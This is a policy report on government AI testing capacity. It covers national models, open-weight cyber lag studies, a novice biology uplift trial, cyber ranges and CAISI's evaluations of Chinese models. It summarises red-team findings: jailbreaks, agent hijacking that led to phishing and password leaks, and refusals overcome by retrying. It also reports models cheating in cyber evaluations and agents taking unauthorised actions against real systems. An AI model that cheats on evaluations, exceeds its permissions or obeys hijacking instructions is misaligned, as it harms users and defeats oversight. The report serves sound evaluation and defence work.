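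Another of its indicators grades countries on controlling how developers deploy AI. Five of the 24 countries earned one of the top two grades, which both require a regulator to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. A country can therefore stop an AI product even if it has no AI institute with the power to do so. The criteria do not require the regulator to have tested the system first, and the World Internet Conference's wider method counts decisions by data protection and competition authorities. Such an authority could act against a chatbot that leaks personal data, but it would know much less about what to look for in a model that helps someone write malicious software.

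### Change since 2023

Judging whether building is outpacing testing requires comparing figures over time. Sixteen governments backed sovereign AI projects in 2023, and 67 countries had them by August 2026. Two governments had announced safety institutes by the end of 2023, and there are now about a dozen such bodies, counting Schwab and colleagues' eleven and the American centre. Testing grew faster in percentage terms because it started from almost nothing, but about fifty more countries now build, while about ten more have a body that tests or will one day.

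The counts also come from different dates. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British institute, but the announcement they cite dates from the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Network has had the same ten members since November 2024. France, India and Germany have since created or announced institutes, though India's and Germany's have hardly begun work. The CNAS index grew from 50 model projects in January 2026 to about 60 in August.

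Comparing each country with its own past is safer than comparing countries, because the definitions change less. The trend is clearest in South Korea, where the ratio is due to rise from 36 to 1 in 2024 to 224 to 1 in 2027. Spending on chips inflates both figures, but it is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise unless chips take a much larger share of the later budget, which is possible. The safety budget is also growing, so Korean testers are gaining resources while falling further behind model builders.

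India's government set its budgets for model building and testing in 2024 and has since approved 20 models, but its safety institute had still not been formally established in October 2026. The United Arab Emirates produced Falcon in 2023 and K2-V2 in 2025 without setting up any known government body to test models. Model building is advancing faster than testing in both countries, though the gap in the Emirates is hard to measure because nobody has published what the models cost.

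Japan has moved the other way. Its institute's supplementary budget rose 23-fold in a year, partly because the first budget was so small, while the economy ministry's funding for chips and AI nearly quadrupled. If the Cabinet Office meets its staffing targets, Japan will be one of the few model-building countries where testing capacity is catching up.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 but has been slow to hire. Britain still has the strongest testers in the table, but its priorities are shifting. The institute's regular funding is roughly flat before inflation, while the new £1.1 billion plan is for building. The extra money in the latest Budget could restore the balance between building and testing if enough of it reaches the institute.

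Better evidence should follow, since Schwab and colleagues propose repeating their survey after twelve months and the World Internet Conference plans a report every year. But neither study counts evaluators or adds up what governments spend on them, so tracking staff and spending will still depend on lawmakers and journalists asking for the figures, as they did in South Korea.

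## Whether models behind the frontier need dangerous-capability tests

No government appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation of its own national model, and there is a reasonable case for not testing. Nearly all national models are behind the frontier, and anyone who wants an AI model's help with an attack can download a stronger one. A government that assigns scarce testers to its own model may therefore learn little of use. The opposing view is that a model well behind the best in the world can still be capable enough to do serious harm.

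### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal risk of a model is the harm its release makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Suppose a criminal wants help breaking into company networks and can run any model on the internet. Motif 3, the strongest model from South Korea's state competition, scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026 (Willison 2026), and it needs much less hardware because it has 27 billion parameters against Motif 3's 314 billion. GLM-5.2 scored 53. If the index is a fair guide to hacking ability, the release of Motif 3 did not improve the criminal's best option.

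The argument is stronger for the three teams still in the competition, whose models scored between 31 and 37. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 11 points more than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. All three Korean models therefore scored lower in August than GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that Z.ai had already replaced.

Better safeguards on the national model would not change this, because a criminal can pick a model without them. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

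Testing weak domestic models also takes evaluators away from strong foreign ones. South Korea's evaluators had about two months of one person's time for each model they covered. Even the British institute picked only the two models it thought most likely to lead the field for its study of open-weight models. A compulsory test would also delay small projects that do some good, such as models for languages that commercial developers neglect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts such models among the main benefits of open weights.

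The argument is sound only if attackers switch to the better model. A fraudster who targets Koreans, for example, might well prefer a weaker model that writes better Korean. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three things: the time between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one, the time attackers need to change tools, and the date of a real attack. Researchers have measured the first fairly well and the other two hardly at all.

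A single score can also hide a specialist ability. South Korea plans to train one of its national models on security data, which could make it unusually good at finding software flaws even if it is mediocre overall.

Comparing each model only with those already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose novices complete some dangerous task 5 percent of the time with internet access alone, 9 percent with the best open-weight model available, 13 percent with its successor, and 17 percent with the model after that. Each release adds four percentage points, which a tester might reasonably tolerate, but together the releases more than triple the success rate. A government that relies on marginal risk therefore needs to compare each new model with the original baseline as well as the latest one.

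Finally, somebody has to have tested the stronger models, and those models have to remain available. Britain and the United States have tested several leading Chinese models, so for now a smaller country can rely on their work. It is less certain that the stronger models will remain available. Consensus Drift reports that Meta's internal review found that the chemical and biological abilities of its Muse Spark model crossed the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, and that Meta judged the model unsuitable for open release in its current form. If the other leading developers also withheld their models, a government's model could become the strongest one that anyone can download. That had not happened by the autumn, when Chinese developers were still releasing weights and Artificial Analysis had begun covering a model called Muse Spark Open.

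### What a model can do, whatever its rank

The difficulty of breaking into a badly defended network does not depend on which model is currently the best. If the frontier models of February could do it, a model that reaches their level in July can too, even if a dozen others are better by then. "Sub-frontier" describes only a model's rank, so testers cannot use the label to judge whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous.

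The case for testing therefore depends on how dangerous the frontier has already become and how long other models take to reach the same level. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that the British institute had seen since it began testing. The best evidence of how long other models take to catch up comes from a study the institute published in July.

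### The British study of the open-weight lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed one of about the same ability and counted the months between their release dates.

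It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works from the finished product). Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight needed an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

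The other test was a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. The main one, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
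| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated company network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The institute summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The summary slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse than that on the network. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

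The results are somewhat reassuring about how capable these models were. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. A real company would also be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model at this level could help a competent hacker work faster, but it could not carry out the whole attack on its own.

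However, safeguards barely impeded GLM-5.2, and a few repeat attempts overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals. The runs were also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

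The institute describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If the lag holds, open-weight models would match the April models between August and November 2026. The institute warns against assuming this, because the study could not show whether open-weight developers would repeat such a large jump.

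Some models behind the frontier are getting better at exploiting security flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in a joint British and American test published on 23 July, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). ExploitBench measures whether a model can write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24 percent, and the leading closed models were still well ahead. In August, Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

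Estimates of the lag depend on the measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about a year behind, based on 2025 data from an index of 39 general benchmarks. A later study, which rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals, found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, according to a 4o4-ai repost of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. Those studies and the British one don't cover biology, but SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biological tasks.

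### How far behind is Motif 3?

These estimates are all for Chinese models, but governments need to know how far their own models lag the frontier. The same method works for a national model if a public index has scored both it and older frontier models. The lag is the number of months between the national model's release and that of the earliest leading model with the same score on the same version of the index.

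Motif 3, released in July 2026, scored 47 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Korean news site Edaily (Kim, 2026). In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had published version 4.1 scores of 46 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 55 for GPT-5.5. The two versions are close enough to compare because the August update moved most models by less than a point, generally upwards (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

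Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is therefore roughly level with Motif 3, and GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead. Gemini came out after Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, and GPT-5.5 came out in April. Leading models thus first reached Motif 3's level between February and April, so Motif 3 was three to five months behind the frontier when it was released.

The lag would be longer if an earlier model had already reached 47, but the evidence is against this. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on an older version of the index, compared with 53 for Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2. Even if Opus 4.6 did reach 47 on the newer version, the estimate would barely change, because it was also released in February.

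Those older scores show why the versions have to match. Gemini scored 57 on one version and 46 on another, although the model had not changed. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 dropped further, from 42 in August (Artificial Analysis, *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4*, 2026) to 14 on a later version with harder tests (Artificial Analysis, *Solar Pro 4*). An official who compared scores from different versions could easily be wrong by a year.

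The index has no test of hacking or biological weapons, so the lag on dangerous abilities could be longer or shorter than the index suggests. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* reports that the model scored 83 on a set of difficult science questions, behind all five Chinese models it was compared with. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 75, about 11 points ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Working at a command line is a large part of hacking, and the British institute considered DeepSeek V4-Pro important enough to test. Motif 3 is at least as good a candidate for testing, though these are the developer's own figures and some of its high scores may come from tuning the model to well-known tests.

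### Training compute as a trigger for testing

The main attraction of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas a public index can rate a model only once it exists. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and South Korea's is 10^26. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 also sets a threshold of 10^26, as Schwab and colleagues explain.

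The rule of thumb for estimating training compute, six operations per parameter per token, follows from how training works. For each token of training text, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much work again, or four more operations. For the larger version of Apertus, the Swiss model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is

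6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is below the European threshold and only about 6 percent of the Californian and South Korean ones. By outside estimates, no developer based in Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, so a threshold at that level excludes every national model from those places, regardless of its capabilities.

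Such thresholds miss models like Motif 3. It uses only 13.2 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 10^24 operations. Apertus took about six times as many operations, yet CNAS places it far behind the frontier, while Motif 3 was three to five months behind. Apertus is about ten months older, and developers get more from the same amount of computing every year, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

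The rule also leaves out any training after the main run. Motif Technologies trained six specialist models by rewarding good answers, trained another for software engineering, and then combined their skills in one model. The estimate of 10^24 includes none of that computing. GLM-5.2 gained the 11 points over GLM-5.1 without adding parameters, so a tester who looked only at the number of parameters would have missed the improvement.

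The threshold is close to useless for fine-tuned models such as Qatar's Fanar if it counts only the extra training and not the much larger training run that produced the base model.

Users can also add computing when they run a model. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters at a time, so a run of 100 million tokens on the British institute's simulated network takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the European threshold. This is far less computing than training uses, but it can still determine how far an attack gets.

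The effect also appears in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), which tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on writing rules to detect intruders in a computer network. Some open-weight models reached the benchmark's usual step limit before they could finish. When the researchers relaxed the limit, open-weight models earned the two highest scores. The task is defensive, but in any test, a model that looks weak under a tight limit may only need more steps.

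Compute thresholds are still useful for identifying the largest models early, but falling below a threshold is a poor reason to exempt a model from testing. A government that funds a model can measure its abilities directly.

### Fine-tuned, small and near-frontier models

National models differ enough that neither side's argument gives one answer for all of them.

The marginal-risk argument is strong for a fine-tuned model on a foreign base, such as K2-Think or ALLaM, because an attacker can download the original Qwen or Llama. Under this argument, only the changes made by the extra training need testing. The developer could remove refusals from both the base and the finished model, ask them the same hacking and biology questions, and compare the scores. Under the absolute-ability argument, somebody must also have tested the base properly, because otherwise a small difference between the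 two models proves very little. A large difference would call for more testing, and one is possible, since MBZUAI's training brought K2-Think, which is built on an older Qwen model, close to OpenAI's o3 in mathematics.

Small models trained from scratch, such as EuroLLM and ALIA, have the strongest case for exemption from dangerous-capability tests. Both sides should accept a simple screening test, in which the developer compares the model with a stronger open-weight one that a competent institute has already tested. If the national model is clearly worse at every relevant task, it needs no further testing. A low parameter count alone should not exempt a model, however. Qwen 3.8 has only 27 billion parameters but outscored Motif 3.

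The screening test needs to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, according to CAISI, the American testing centre. OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models this way. It retrained them to behave as harmfully as possible and reported that even then they did not reach its threshold for high capability. A public developer with far less money could copy the approach on a smaller scale.

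The marginal-risk argument does not exempt a model from testing if a government builds it to compete with the frontier. If the model is better than anything people can already download, its release adds risk by definition. Both arguments then support full testing before release, including uplift studies, and a pause long enough to act on the results. South Korea's planned frontier programme falls into this group, and Motif 3 came close to it. According to Consensus Drift, Japan, India and Germany are also training models from scratch and aiming for the frontier.

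Cost may not keep this group small for long. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices, and they call it the best open model from outside China. They present this as good news for governments that want their own models, but it also means that a government could afford a near-frontier model before hiring anyone able to test it.

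## What weapons and cyber tests demand of a small state

A government that decides to test its model for dangerous abilities must also choose how thoroughly to test it. The British institute's tests range from question sets, which a few people can run, to trials with human volunteers. The more expensive tests usually give better evidence, but a small state can't afford all of them.

### From question sets to human trials

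Expert-written questions are the cheapest kind of test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. To set a baseline for models, the British institute first gave the questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models were scoring up to 60 percent higher than the biologists.

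Most of the cost of a question-and-answer test comes at the start, when specialists write the questions and other specialists answer them. After that, testers can reuse the questions on each new model at little cost, with other language models marking the answers. But a good score measures only the model's knowledge, which a user may not be able to apply.

Long tasks come closer to real use. In some, the institute asks a model for complete instructions for a laboratory procedure and scores them out of ten. It checked the scoring by trying some of the instructions in a laboratory. Other long tasks test agents, which work through many steps with software tools. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the agent must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to reach a hidden piece of text.

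The computing for agent tasks is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average cost, running 70 tasks five times each would cost about $3,500. A lower token limit would save money but miss some of what models can do, since they solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

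Skilled staff cost more than computing. The institute's engineers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, which raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points. Staff also have to read the records of what the agents did, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A tester who checked only the scores could credit a model with an attack it never carried out.

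Simulated networks cost even more, because specialists have to build a whole company's computer system for the model to attack. Controlled trials with people cost the most, especially when the volunteers do physical work in a laboratory.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of.

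The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their supplies from a list that included items they didn't need. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used the models.

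Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure of success. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three, against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This difference was not meaningful, and there was no statistically significant difference on any individual task either.

The models did seem to help a little with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, and the gap was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all.

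The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, and the outside experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the researchers' planning formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to reliably detect a rise from the observed 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent.

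A cheaper, written test had produced a more worrying result. In the British institute's study, people without expertise who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a difficult virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The two results are compatible, because writing good instructions is easier than carrying them out. Participants in both groups of the American trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A state that ran only the written test might therefore overestimate the danger, but relying on the 2025 trial might lead it to underestimate the danger, because models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst case.

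### What the trial took

Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 paid hours in total. At the state's minimum wage of $15 an hour, their pay would come to about $340,000, before the cost of staff, materials or the building. India's entire budget for Safe and Trusted AI is less than $500,000 a year.

The laboratory met biosafety level 2, a standard that many hospitals and universities already meet. Size is a bigger obstacle. The researchers ran morning and afternoon sessions five days a week for eight weeks. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and if the sessions were equally full, about 75 people were working at once.

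The trial also needed many people besides its volunteers. The paper has twelve authors. Two coordinators carried samples to the assessors so that the assessors would not learn who had used a model, and an independent statistician assigned people to the groups. A panel of three judged who had attended enough sessions. An ethics board and a biosafety committee oversaw the work, and an advisory board of ten, including specialists in virology and national security, approved publication. The main AI companies helped design and run the trial, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for it and had a seat on the advisory board. A government would want its tests to be more independent of the developers.

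The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. A government could use a trial like this to decide on a release only if it was willing to delay the model for most of a year. The trial is more useful for checking how far cheaper tests can be trusted, and researchers in any country can use the findings.

### The 32-step network attack

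The British institute's best-known simulated network is "The Last Ones", the setting for the 32-step attack in its comparison of open-weight and closed models. The model starts with access to one part of the four-section network and has to explore, break into other machines and finally take over the whole network. Short tasks test each skill separately, while this attack requires the model to follow a long plan and recover from its own mistakes.

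According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version finished in six of ten. An OpenAI model finished in two of ten, Money Today reported in *Can't verify safety before launch?*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which may be the same model after further runs.

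A model that succeeds in two of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, so the difference between two and three successes could easily be due to chance. Two successes still matter, because an attacker needs only one and can keep trying. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $85 per run, the price of a full run with a Claude Opus model, two successes in ten would cost $425 each. Breaking into a real, defended company would probably cost more.

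A range also goes out of date. The institute spent part of 2026 building harder ones with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts took five months to build it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, though the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

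GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

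A small state would struggle to justify spending five months on a test that the best models pass at the first attempt. But it mostly needs to test weaker models, and an older cyber range can still distinguish between those. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in only one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If the British institute lent out its older ranges, a small state could skip most of the building work.

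A small state that pays for its own model would also have more time to test it, because it can set the release date itself. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, one of the British institute's staff explained that it chose automated tests early on partly because it often has only a short period with a model before release.

### Six inputs

Between them, the biology and cyber cases show what a state needs before it can run the full set of tests.

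| Input | Purpose | Where a small state might find it | Can others supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons scientists with security clearances | Write questions and judge whether an answer would work | A defence laboratory, if there is one | Partly, under contract |
| Classified threat knowledge | Show which steps really hold attackers back | Intelligence and police services | Only close allies |
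| Cyber ranges | Test long attacks | The national cyber agency | Yes |
| Computing power | Run the model many times | A public supercomputer or rented servers | Yes |
| Secure handling of results | Keep findings from helping attackers | The defence ministry or cyber agency | Advice only |
| Containment | Keep agents inside the test | The cyber agency, with new equipment | Software, but not supervision |

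Weapons scientists and classified knowledge matter most for biology and chemistry. A university biologist can write a hard question about viruses, but may not know whether the answer would remove a real obstacle for someone trying to cause harm. Governments sometimes know this from intelligence or past defence work. In describing its first year of work, AISI gave this as a reason for governments to run tests themselves.

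The test material and results also need protection. A report that explains which model gives the best help with a dangerous procedure, and where it goes wrong, would help an attacker. The British institute doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason. Developers also worry about what outsiders might do with an unreleased model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts for a Google-supported project at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank.

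Schwab and colleagues note that containment became more urgent in 2026, when testers at the British institute and two frontier developers recorded agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems during evaluations. A state that wants to run agent tests needs an isolated network and someone who watches the runs and can stop them.

### What small states already have

A small state's national cyber agency is the best place to start testing models' cyber abilities. Its staff know how attacks work, many of them have security clearances, and some agencies already train people on simulated networks. Britain's AI institute relied on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre for its hardest simulated networks, and France included its cybersecurity agency in its AI institute from the beginning.

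Such an agency would still need a few engineers who know how to get the best performance out of a model. Without them, it might run a capable model with poor tools and conclude that it is harmless. The agency would also have to take people away from defending hospitals and power companies, which is hard to do when attackers are using AI more.

A public health laboratory has less to offer but is still useful. Its microbiologists can answer question sets to provide a human baseline and judge whether a model's instructions make sense, and it usually has the right biosafety level. But its staff specialise in identifying diseases, which is different from knowing what would make a biological weapon work. It also can't give up its benches to 75 novices for a summer, because it needs them to test the country's blood samples.

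A few small states have some of the expertise the tests require. Switzerland has the Spiez Laboratory, a federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Its scientists could help test Apertus, the Swiss national model, if the government asked them to. Many states with national models have no equivalent and would have to borrow the expertise or spend years building it.

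### Borrowed tools and people

Software is the easiest part of testing to borrow. Besides Inspect, the British institute has released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, and a toolkit for running agents in isolated environments. In June 2026 it published parts of its engineering set-up. It has since added optstop, which saves computing by ending a test once the result is clear enough, and Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did. A competent team of three or four could probably run a respectable set of automated tests on a national model with these tools alone.

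The free tools do not include the most important questions, because the British institute keeps its biology and chemistry questions private. A small state can therefore copy the method but must write or obtain those questions itself.

Contractors can write some of the test material, as they do for the EU's AI Office, but few are available. Two of that office's contractors, METR and SecureBio, also had people working on the biology trial. A small government would compete for the same people with the EU, Britain and the AI companies. Foreign contractors may also lack clearance to see what the government's intelligence services know.

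Neighbouring states could share the fixed costs. If ten governments split the wages for a trial like the one in Massachusetts, each would pay about $34,000. The three Gulf states with national models share a language, have plenty of money and lack testers, so they look like natural partners. But a shared institute would know the weaknesses of each member's model, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates cut off relations with Qatar from 2017 to 2021. European states are better placed, because they already share a regulator and a court.

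Pooling also works less well across languages. A novice who reads only Arabic or Swahili can find fewer good textbooks and videos online than one who reads English, so the same model might help that novice more than it helped the students in Massachusetts. Countries where a language is spoken are the most likely to study this, and they would need local volunteers.

A government that relies on outside tools and staff for testing must still decide for itself how much risk to accept. A contractor, or a foreign institute that agrees to run the test, can report that a model completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts. An official then has to know that nobody was defending the simulated network, ask whether the country's hospitals are better defended, and have the authority to delay the model's release. That takes a few well-informed people inside the government, and a state can hire them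 long before it can afford a laboratory trial.

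## When one country's institute tests another country's model

A foreign institute can test most national models without permission, because their developers publish the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regularly tests Chinese models this way, and members of the International Network have tested downloadable models together. A government could also invite a foreign institute to test its model before release. The two states would need an agreement, because the testers would handle a model that nobody outside the country had seen.

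### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of NIST, tests new models from five companies before release, according to *Can't verify safety before launch?*. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the Chinese developers have no say in these. CAISI published at least five of these evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026.

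| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind overall and 4 months in hacking |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the British institute | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well behind the American leaders |

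In the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American lead was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to obey such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

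For models like these, CAISI downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers instead of using the developer's service, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. The developer therefore can't see the questions or put a safer version online during the test.

To turn scores into a lag in months, CAISI (2026) borrows a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

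p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as able as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

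The formula treats ability as a single quantity, but models are better at some tasks than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but solved an estimated 32 percent of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 46 percent for Opus 4.6. A government worried about cyberattacks should rely mainly on the hacking score rather than the average.

### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

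CAISI has a conflict of interest. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department also wants American companies to win customers abroad. CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST lists among its duties protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards.

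The results are more even-handed than this suggests. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for the same work. Seven months later it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The best evidence in CAISI's favour comes from Britain, which is an American ally but has no Chinese competitor that it might want to look bad. Britain's AI Security Institute used different tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about as good at short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6.

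DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with models that were two months old. CAISI has a reasonable answer to the charge that it picks tests that make Chinese models look bad. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public, which made it hard for DeepSeek to train on the questions. V4 Pro did much worse on those two than its public scores would predict. However, outsiders can't check the two non-public benchmarks. CAISI also calculated the model's hacking score from only part of the task set, so that score is less reliable than the others.

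The comparison of safeguards is weaker. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including the companies' filters, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters. This is fair for anyone who downloads the weights, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's own service, which could have filters that CAISI did not test. CAISI acknowledges that results there might differ.

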